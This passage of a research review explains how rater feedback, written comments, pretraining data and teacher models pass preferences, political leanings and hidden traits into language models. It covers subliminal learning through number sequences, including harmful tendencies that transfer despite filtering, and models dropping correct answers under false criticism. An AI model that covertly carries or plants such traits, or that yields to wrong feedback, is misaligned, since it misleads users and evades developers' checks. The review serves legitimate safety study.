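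| Share of feedback from the whole population | Choice divergence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, both copies learned from the same mix of people but not from identical samples, so 3.8% gives some idea of how much divergence chance produces. The directional gap fell from 0.057 to 0.009. The pooled copies agreed with each other because both had moved towards the preferences of the whole population. Those preferences can also lean one way, so the copies weren't necessarily neutral.

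Opposed leanings also do not cancel out if the prompts identify whose preferences the model is learning. In another exploratory run, half of the preferences came from Democrats and half from Republicans, and each prompt named the user's party. Mistral learned to answer the two groups differently on 19% to 24% of new questions, depending on the prompt format, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 3% to 4%. A developer who tested Mistral without naming a party could therefore miss much of what it had learned.

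Real audiences are much less divided than 90/10. The same research group separately reported an experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The partisan gap was 10 percentage points in one task and 20 in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. In a simplified market with two models and equally large parties, these gaps would produce audiences of about 55/45 and 60/40. The reward gap for a 60/40 audience is 0.41, less than a fifth of the 2.2 for a 90/10 audience. Users of the same party also don't all give the same feedback.

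### How far does a leaning spread?

Raters' political leanings can affect a model's answers on topics the raters never discussed. Törnberg and colleagues removed all questions about one area, such as economic policy, from the training data and tested the copies on that area alone. Averaged over four areas, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still differed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt format. Between two-thirds and somewhat more than four-fifths of the directional gap remained. Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's answers changed without consistently following party lines. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so its results are weak evidence either way.

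A model could plausibly pick up party lines, because people who hold one of a party's positions often hold the others too, and pretraining text reflects this. A model that learns to favour Democrats' answers on gun control might shift on healthcare without any healthcare data. Tastes only loosely connected with politics are harder to predict.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether teaching a model a sports preference through SFT also changes its political views. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to name a favourite sports team from the American South, and another on 98 examples to name a team from a coastal state. Terry then asked both copies and the original model to rate their support for nine political positions and groups from 0 to 9, hypothesizing that the southern copy would become more conservative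 and the coastal copy more liberal.

Both copies moved away from the original model, but they gave similar answers to each other. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did. The original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both copies often rated theirs at 0. They also occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, though the original almost always rated it at 9.

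The copies' answers were too inconsistent to treat as settled political views. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, whereas the copies spread their probability over many numbers. When Terry asked for reasons, the copies often gave irrelevant or contradictory ones. After rating gay marriage at 1, the southern copy once replied, "My response should have been a 9".

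Terry suggests that training on blunt opinions may have taught the model to express opinions at all, since the original usually denies having any. The training may also have made the model less coherent, which would scatter its answers without any political cause. A third copy trained to name a favourite colour would have helped to separate these explanations from an effect of sport. The experiment shows that training on a harmless-looking preference can change a model's political answers, but not that the model adopts the politics people associate with that preference.

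### Do political leanings come from pretraining instead?

A chatbot can lean left even if its raters don't, because the web text it learned from may already lean left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cover every training stage except the final reinforcement learning, whose data is mostly mathematics and code.

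| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents are rarer in the later data but much more one-sided. The true left-to-right ratios may be even higher, because the classifiers mistook left-leaning news articles for neutral ones more often than they did right-leaning articles. However, the ratio doesn't show whether the chosen answers lean further left than the rejected ones, which matters most for DPO.

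To compare the training data with the models' behaviour, Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides and grouped the answers into eight issues, such as migration and welfare. They then estimated the stance of the training documents on the same issues. The correlation between the model's stances and the documents' was 0.91 or 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model, depending on the pretraining dataset, and 0.96 after SFT. The base model thus already had much the same pattern of views before any SFT or preference training, though it expressed them weakly.

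This is good evidence that pretraining sets a direction, but it doesn't rule out later influences. All the datasets lean the same way on each issue, so an SFT model that matches its SFT data will also match its pretraining data. Correlation also measures the pattern of views across issues, not their strength. The views in the SFT data were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and a model could become more partisan during SFT with hardly any change in the correlation. The researchers note that correlation doesn't establish cause.

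The evidence that pretraining is the source is stronger for social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints. They compared the probability each gave to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, with the probability it gave to a version calling them diligent. In a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed within roughly the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed largely stable through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some types of stereotype.

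This method works on both base models and chat models, because neither has to answer a question. But for the same reason, it doesn't show what a chat model would say to a user. Raters may teach a model to reject a stereotype in conversation while the sentence probabilities barely change. That would fit Ali and colleagues' finding that feedback changed the toxicity of models' answers.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Bladon and Bent described incidents to the models, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted less justifiably, to separate a preference for a country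 from a habit of picking the first answer.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, at −0.15 in log-odds. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It still favoured China, though less strongly, when told to be as neutral as possible. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so memorised facts about the real China can't be the whole explanation.

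The pattern across companies is less clear. After pretraining, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Bladon and Bent count this as six of seven models moving in the direction associated with their maker. With only seven models, that count isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125), but the result is significant in a test that accounts for the size of the shifts (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Moving against China also doesn't necessarily mean that a model favours its maker's country. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, though its English scores are unreliable because it rarely began its reply with either of the permitted letters.

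The test may understate the preferences of base models, which are worse at answering questions, and overstate those of chat models. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen explain its reasoning before it answered, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. The experiment also doesn't fully support their title. The companies don't disclose enough to separate the effect of people's ratings from that of the rest of the later training or of a deliberate policy on China.

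Later training can also weaken a geopolitical preference. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) measured how much a model's answers about disputed territories depend on the language of the question. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM scored 94.2 on this measure of bias, while BLOOMZ, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 37.1.

These findings can all be true, because the studies measured different leanings in different ways. Web text probably supports welfare spending and contains plenty of stereotypes, so a base model picks these up early. Web text may contain no consistent view on whether China or Indonesia is right in an imaginary dispute over airspace, so later training could have more influence there. On the left-right questions people usually mean when they call a chatbot biased, pretraining most likely sets the direction of the leaning and later training changes its strength.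 But Törnberg's results with Republican audiences show that feedback can also push a model in the opposite direction.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, proposes that developers make models lean left by training them to be harmless and honest, even when neither the web text nor the raters are slanted. According to Hagendorff, a harmless model will oppose discrimination and exclusion, and an honest one will accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, and these positions are closer to the left. Developers' written aims don't mention authority, loyalty or tradition, which conservatives tend to value more. If this is right, a rater with no political views could produce a left-leaning model by following the guidelines, and the lean would not be leakage of the rater's preferences.

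The argument about honesty is plausible where a political dispute depends on facts. The argument about harm is weaker, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion consider it a serious harm, for example, and the men and women in Ali's study disagreed about how toxic the same answers were. Raters who are told only to avoid harm can therefore still be influenced by their leanings. Hagendorff attributes the bias to training after pretraining, but the Olmo 3 base model already leaned left on most issues. The argument also doesn't explain Qwen's preference for China, since neither harmlessness nor honesty requires a model to take China's side against Japan.

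## How does written feedback pass on its writer's preferences?

Training on written comments is meant to teach a model habits that remain when the comments are no longer given. The model can also learn the commenter's preferences this way.

### Imitating the revised answer

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to comments, then trained it to imitate the revisions. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that early work of this kind left the comment out of the training example, so the model learned to give the revised answer to the original prompt.

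Suppose a commenter responds to a model's advice about running shoes with "A specialist running brand would be better", and the model's revision recommends Brooks. The finished example contains only the question and the revised answer, so anyone who checks the data later won't see that a comment prompted the recommendation.

The revision may also contain changes the commenter never requested. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, warn that a model correcting one fact may also change an answer's organisation, level of detail or style. SFT on the revision teaches all these changes, so the trained model learns the revising model's preferences along with the commenter's.

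Developers can keep only the revisions that improve on the first answer, but a judge model may not identify those revisions. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers and had models revise the answers with and without comments. When only the revision made with a comment fixed the error, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision 81% of the time if a small model had written both versions, but only 55% of the time if a larger model had.

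### Keeping the comment in the prompt

A developer can instead keep the comment in the model's input during training, so that the model learns how to respond to comments. In principle, the commenter's preference then affects the model's answers only when a user expresses the same preference. For example, the model learns to recommend Brooks when someone asks for a specialist brand.

The drawback is that first answers, written before any comment arrives, may hardly improve. Song and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with comments from Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows scores for first answers, as the percentage correct for the puzzles and mathematics and from 1 to 10 for writing.

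| Test | Before training | Scores only | Comment in prompt | Self-distillation | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

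On most of these tests, keeping the comment in the prompt did little better than training on scores alone. Binary Matrix is a large exception, which suggests that a habit learned with comments in the prompt can carry over to prompts without them. But the training also rewarded first answers directly, so the comments may not explain all of the improvement.

The last column is for training that also includes comment prediction, which minimises −log p(c | x, y), where c is the comment, x the prompt and y the answer. First answers improved a great deal, even though this loss never includes a better answer. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own work without a commenter, and Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds. If the original commenter often asked for specialist brands, the model's criticism of its own work might include the same request.

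### Learning from a copy that has seen the comment

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the comment in its prompt. Both start from the same weights, so the comment is the teacher's only extra information.

In Song and colleagues' version, the teacher writes a revised answer, and training maximises the average, over these revisions, of

[ π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁) ] × A(x₀, y₁)

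Here x₀ is the original prompt, x₁ is that prompt followed by the first answer and the comment, and y₁ is the revision. π(y₁ | x₀) is the probability that the model would give the revision in response to the original prompt alone. The advantage A is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the model's first answers to the same prompt. The developer chooses the reference probability π_ref, and this choice affects whether the comment writer's preference passes to the model.

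Suppose π_ref is π(y₁ | x₁), the probability with which the model actually wrote the revision. With R for the reward and a sum over all possible answers y, the comment then cancels out:

Σ π(y | x₁) × [ π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁) ] × R(x₀, y) = Σ π(y | x₀) × R(x₀, y)

The right-hand side is the average reward of the model's first answers, which doesn't depend on the comment. The baseline in A doesn't change this, because its average effect on the update is zero. The comment helps the model find good answers, but if the reward doesn't depend on the brand, the commenter's taste in brands doesn't affect the objective.

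This ratio is unstable in practice because, for a long answer, it is the product of hundreds of ratios, one for each token. Song and colleagues got better results by replacing π_ref with the student's own current probability, held constant. Each update then raises log π(y₁ | x₀) in proportion to A. They regard the resulting bias as mild, and it was mild on their tests, but it allows the feedback writer's preferences to influence the student.

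Under this method, a commenter's preference spreads best when the comments are otherwise useful. For example, suppose first answers earn an average reward of 0.4 and revisions earn 0.9, because the comments correct a real mistake about cushioning. The same comments favour specialist brands, and 60% of the revisions recommend Brooks. Revisions that recommend Brooks have the same average advantage, 0.5, as those that recommend other brands, so training moves the model towards recommending Brooks 60% of the time on those prompts, even though recommending Brooks earns no extra reward. If the comments correct nothing, the revisions earn no more than the first answers, the advantage averages zero, and training doesn't move the model towards the commenter's preference.

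Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave the reward out of the loss. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the teacher doesn't write a revision. As in on-policy distillation, it grades the student's answer y token by token, here with the feedback f in its prompt. Training minimises the sum, over every position t in the answer, of

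KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed at each step. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher lowers the probability of the few tokens that caused the mistake and leaves most of the others nearly unchanged.

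SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on recent programming contest problems from 27.9% to 48.8%. Reinforcement learning on scores alone reached 41.2%, and imitating the teacher's successful answers, much as Scheurer and colleagues did, reached 42.7%. Very small models benefited less, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with scores alone.

The feedback in those programming tests consisted of error messages, failed tests and the model's own correct solutions, none of which contain a commenter's opinions. When a person writes the feedback, SDPO has no term to separate corrections from matters of taste, so whatever the comment changes in the teacher's predictions becomes a target for the student.

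### How a comment becomes a standing preference

Take an invented model that recommends Brooks in 10% of its answers about running shoes, and in 60% after a comment favouring specialist brands. Suppose that 20% of the shoe questions in the training data come with such a comment. The student doesn't see the comments, so it can't tell these questions from the others. It has to fit one probability to all of them, and the distillation target is the average:

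0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

The trained model recommends Brooks twice as often as before, including to people who expressed no preference. The preference for Brooks is now in the weights, so it persists when no comment is present.

The 20% figure applies to a loss that averages the teacher's probabilities. SFT on revised answers does this, and so does the KL divergence when the teacher's distribution comes first. The SDPO formula above puts the student's distribution first, so it averages the log-odds instead and gives a target of about 16%. The difference matters more when commenters disagree. The table adds comments against specialist brands, which divide the odds of Brooks by the same factor by which the favourable comments multiply them.

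| Comments on shoe questions | Target when averaging probabilities | Target when averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 20% for specialist brands | 20% | 16% |
| 20% for and 20% against | 18% | 10% |

When the loss averages probabilities, the opposing comments do little to offset the favourable ones, because they can lower a 10% recommendation rate by at most ten points, whereas the favourable comments raise it by fifty. So a developer can't assume that equal numbers of commenters with opposite tastes will cancel out. Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric divergence in their experiments instead of the formula above, so neither column describes their training exactly.

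These figures also assume a fixed teacher, whereas Hübotter and colleagues usually update the teacher slowly to follow the student. In the invented example, the favourable comment multiplies the odds of recommending Brooks by 13.5. Once the student recommends Brooks 20% of the time, the same comment raises an updated teacher's rate to 77%, and the new average is 31%. The next round gives 42%. The rate keeps rising as long as the same comments continue, although real commenters would probably stop asking for specialist brands once the answers recommended them. Tying the teacher partly to the original model, as Hübotter and colleagues did in one variant, also limits the rise.

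*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in arithmetic. The teacher was given worked solutions in base nine, while the student saw only the problems, with no mention of base nine. Among calculations that were correct in either base nine or base ten but not both, the untrained teacher wrote 18% in base nine. A student trained with a fixed teacher ended at 7%. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each step, the student reached 89%. When the teacher moved faster still, the share reached 100%, but the student's accuracy collapsed.

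The student learned a convention that appeared only in the teacher's prompt. But every worked solution used base nine, so the signal was far more consistent than a comment on one question in five. The convention also had to be visible in the working. When the prompt gave only the final answer in base nine, the student's share stayed below 4%.

Real comments often contain preferences that shouldn't become defaults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to filter complaints and corrections from real conversations, keeping those that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions in a sample.

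Li and colleagues class a requested change as a requirement if the answer could not be fully valid without it, and as an optional refinement otherwise. For example, a factual correction is a requirement and a cooking analogy is an optional refinement. By this test, a preference for specialist shoe brands is optional unless the user asked for a specialist brand. Li and colleagues warn that if a model is trained on optional refinements in the same way as on requirements, the refinements can become its default behaviour.

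A preference may also spread to other subjects. *RLVF: Learning from Verbal Feedback without Overgeneralization* (2024) describes how models can apply feedback to prompts where it isn't relevant. For example, a comment about running shoes might affect advice about hiking boots, or make the model prefer specialist companies in general.

### Do models follow bad comments?

For a leaning to spread in this way, the teacher must act on comments that it could reasonably ignore. Models certainly act on good comments. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors when given a comment and 86.3% without one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%, so the weaker model depended much more on the comments.

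Models often follow wrong comments too. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. When told that its answer was right, it abandoned less than 3% of its correct answers. Negative comments lowered accuracy most after preference optimization, by about nine percentage points, compared with three or four at earlier stages.

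Training on comments could strengthen this habit. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with comments in view may learn to follow them even when the comments are wrong. In chemistry, a reward can limit the harm, because a revision that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one scores badly. A question about the best running shoe usually has no reference answer, so a reward is less likely to penalize a dubious recommendation.

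But models don't always do what the feedback implies. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models acting as software agents became more likely to issue a command after it had failed. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they issued exactly the same command in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with 0% before it. Most of the increase occurred because the command was in the transcript and the models tended to copy it. The error message, which often repeated parts of the command, didn't reduce the repetition.

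Hübotter and colleagues saw something similar. When they included the student's original answer in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's own attempts led to the same error message or test result as the student's in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when they left it out. A commenter who writes "Stop recommending Nike" might therefore sometimes make the model more likely to recommend Nike. Comments that lean one way don't guarantee that the model will lean the same way, particularly if it is small.

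### What else carries over from the teacher's prompt?

Researchers call the text that only the teacher sees *privileged information*. They use "privileged-information leakage" to mean that the student learns shortcuts from this text that won't be available after training. This is narrower than the leakage of a provider's preferences, but it comes from the same mechanism. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the evidence from mathematical reasoning.

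The signal at each token is the usual grade from on-policy distillation, which here measures how much more likely the hidden text makes that token. In the invented example, the comment raises Brooks from 10% to 60%, for a signal of log 6, or +1.79. All other brands together fall from 90% to 40%, for a signal of −0.81. The formula doesn't account for whether the hidden text is correct or relevant to other users.

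A teacher with a worked solution in its prompt has less use for words of hesitation such as "wait" and "maybe", so it gives them lower probabilities. The student learns to use these words less too, although it still has to find the answer on its own. According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 17% in reasoning models. The developers wanted better mathematics and had not asked for a more confident style, so this is good evidence that text hidden from the student can have side effects on it.

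Comments may be safer than solutions in this respect. Robert and Qader tentatively rank final answers as the riskiest kind of privileged information and feedback on errors among the least risky. They cite Kara and Ersoy, who compared a reference solution with a critique that kept the correct steps of the student's reasoning and rewrote only the wrong ones. The solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the answer, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong. Accuracy was also 5.3 points higher with the critique. Such a critique leaves less room for accidental changes of style, but it would still transmit a preference if the critic treated any brand other than the preferred one as an error.

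*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that information specific to one problem may not transfer reliably to a student that lacks it. This probably limits what a student learns from comments such as "line 73 divides by zero", because it can't predict from a new question which line will fail. A commenter's consistent preferences recur across many prompts, so the student can learn, for example, to favor Brooks in answers about shoes. Such preferences may therefore transfer more easily than the specific corrections that the developer wanted.

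### Does it matter who writes the comments?

The model can also write its own comments, which avoids outside commenters but can reinforce its existing leanings. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction works badly when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that dedicated critics do better. A dedicated critic may therefore improve the comments but also introduce leanings of its own.

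Zuin and colleagues compared comments from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with comments from the student itself. They could compare the two only on chemistry questions, with one student model and two training runs per setting. With both kinds of comment, a fixed teacher worked best. Under one version of the loss, the student trained with its own comments did as well as the best SFT run and kept its general abilities, while the student trained with GPT-5 mini's comments lost some of those abilities. The researchers didn't look for leanings in either set of comments, so the comparison can't show which commenter would pass on more of them.

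The researchers had also tried GPT-5 mini on the base-nine arithmetic. It was instructed to follow the reference solution's conventions, even unusual ones, but had trouble adopting base nine. Its reasoning became so long that they gave up on these runs as too expensive. An outside commenter's habits conflicted with what the developer wanted, though over a rule of arithmetic rather than a matter of taste.

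If the teacher is a different model from the student, the student can pick up the teacher's preferences as well as the commenter's. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a training target that transfers only the difference between the teacher's predictions with and without the comment. If the comment doesn't change the teacher's predictions, the target is the student's current behaviour. This should keep out a teacher's existing fondness for Brooks, but it would still pass on a commenter's, because that is part of the difference.

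### Has anyone tested a commenter with a hidden leaning?

No published experiment appears to have given a commenter a hidden leaning towards a brand or viewpoint and then measured that leaning in the trained model. Such tests exist for other channels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges passed on traits through their choices, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes student models that acquired a preference from a teacher's text. The claim that a hidden leaning reaches the model through written comments is inferred from evidence about the separate steps.

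The closest experiment used preferences that the commenters expressed openly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied SDPO to users' follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers and commented briefly on each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. The trained model answered new prompts without any comments, and a judge compared its answers with the original model's. The judge preferred the trained model's style more than 85% of the time after 50 comments and more than 95% after 200.

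When the user's taste reversed after 250 comments, the model's soon did too. In another test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. So comments alone can quickly create a preference that lasts without them.

The set-up made the user's preferences easier to pass on than a hidden leaning would be. The simulated user had instructions to comment only on its stated preferences, so nearly every comment pushed in the same direction. The same model played both the user and the judge, with the same description of the user's taste, which may have inflated the scores. The experiment also used comments from only one user at a time, whereas a developer would normally mix comments from many people.

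Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that unrelated messages had almost no effect. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27×4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email. This protects a model from random changes of subject, but not from a comment that favours Brooks in a conversation about shoes, because that comment is relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

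Researchers could test this directly by having one commenter correct real mistakes in shopping advice and another make the same corrections but mention specialist brands in one comment out of five. They could then train a copy of the same checkpoint on each set of comments and ask both copies for recommendations with no comments in the prompt. Varying the share of comments that mention specialist brands would show whether the rate at which the model recommends them matches the average across the comments or exceeds it.

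## What does a model inherit from teacher data of mixed origin?

A teacher model usually writes whole answers, and a student trained on them can copy any opinion or stylistic habit they contain. Students can also acquire a teacher's preferences from text that never mentions those preferences, even from lists of numbers. Developers now often combine answers from several teachers, which makes it much harder to predict whose preferences the student will acquire.

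### Copying what the text shows

SFT teaches a student to reproduce the proportions in its training data. If a teacher recommends Brooks in 60% of its answers about running shoes, the student fits the data best by doing the same. If the developer then sets the student to always give its most probable answer, it will recommend Brooks every time. The student can therefore show a stronger leaning than its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) warns of a similar effect when some bias remains after attempts to remove it from a teacher, because the student might amplify what is left.

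A student trained on several teachers learns a weighted average of their rates, just as it does when only some of the training questions come with a comment. Each teacher's weight is its share of the answers about shoes, not its share of the whole dataset. If one teacher wrote a twentieth of the data but all of the shopping advice, it alone would determine the student's rate.

Text can also carry a viewpoint more subtly. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, used normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment towards subjects such as Catholicism, the UK and Ronald Reagan, even between model families. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, note that this text kept some associations with the favoured subject despite filtering, so a careful inspector might have noticed them. Researchers seem to have studied plain copying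 less, and good measurements of how closely a student adopts an ordinary teacher's visible opinions are hard to find.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, gave the best-known demonstration of subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their procedure and set it out step by step:

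1. The teacher receives a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, learns from the remaining answers by SFT. It never sees the instruction about cats.
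5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud's team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is needed because training on thousands of number sequences might by itself change a model's answers about animals.

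The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a further control, in which Cloud's team shuffled the numbers across all of the teacher's answers to test whether the student was only learning which numbers the teacher used most often. Shuffling kept the same numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts, and transfer fell sharply. In that model, at least, most of the signal must have been in how the numbers followed one another.

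### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, and certain other conditions hold, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change from those weights.

Let the model's output for an input x be w·x, which means multiplying each number in x by a weight and adding up the results. The student has weights w. The teacher started with the same weights, but learning to prefer owls changed them to w + d. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by d·x. One small step of training to reduce the squared error then changes the student's weights by η(d·x)x, where η is a positive step size. To see whether this change points the same way as d, take the product of the two:

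η (d·x) x · d = η (d·x)²

(d·x)² can't be negative, so no input, even one that has nothing to do with owls, moves the student away from the teacher's change. Some inputs have no effect because d·x is zero for them. For small changes, much the same holds in a neural network, where each weight's influence on the output takes the place of x.

If the student starts from different weights, v, its error on x is (w + d − v)·x, and the gap between w and v may be far larger than d. A training step can then point towards d or away from it, so alignment is no longer guaranteed. The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient for alignment, but it doesn't rule out transfer between other models.

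In practice, student models receive numbers sampled from the teacher, which reveal its probabilities only roughly. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. In the paper's controlled test, a few hundred were enough when the student received the teacher's full probabilities.

### What does the student learn?

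Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a single steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal state as it processes text, to shift its behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers measured how an instruction to love cats changed the average activations of Qwen2.5-7B, and used the difference as a vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the instruction, students acquired it. Training also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the learned behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a compatible account, in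 which a bias in the teacher's samples builds up as drift in the student.

This would explain why some preferences don't transfer. Neither adding the vector directly nor training on the teacher's numbers made Qwen choose frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons. It would also explain why transfer works best within one model, because the same direction means different things in different models. When Blank and colleagues steered Olmo 3 with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly instructed Qwen had written. They acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

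Blank's team and Nief's team both found transfer when they trained the student with LoRA, but not when they trained all of its weights. The number of weights LoRA adds depends on a setting called the rank, and Nief's team found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes this. Earlier studies had compared ranks at a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, although lower ranks need larger steps. With the learning rate tuned, models trained at low ranks picked up the preference from 10,000 examples. Models trained at higher ranks or with full fine-tuning also picked it up, but needed far more data, up to a million examples. Variety mattered too, as 40 passes through the same 10,000 examples had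 less effect than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

Feng's result seems to show that LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo also saw transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. The other half of Nief's argument holds up better. In one of Nief's tests, a student was trained on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A developer who tested that student without the prompt would probably have missed most of the effect.

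### Can different models pass on a preference?

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared start is necessary. They used small base models with public training histories so they could vary the starting weights, the pretraining data and its order. The table shows their results with number sequences. A run counts as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

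| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

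Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 runs succeeded, whereas chance would rarely give more than 229. Success therefore doesn't require a shared start, though a shared start makes a very large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language. A developer would presumably notice and avoid this damage. The OLMo models suffered little of it.

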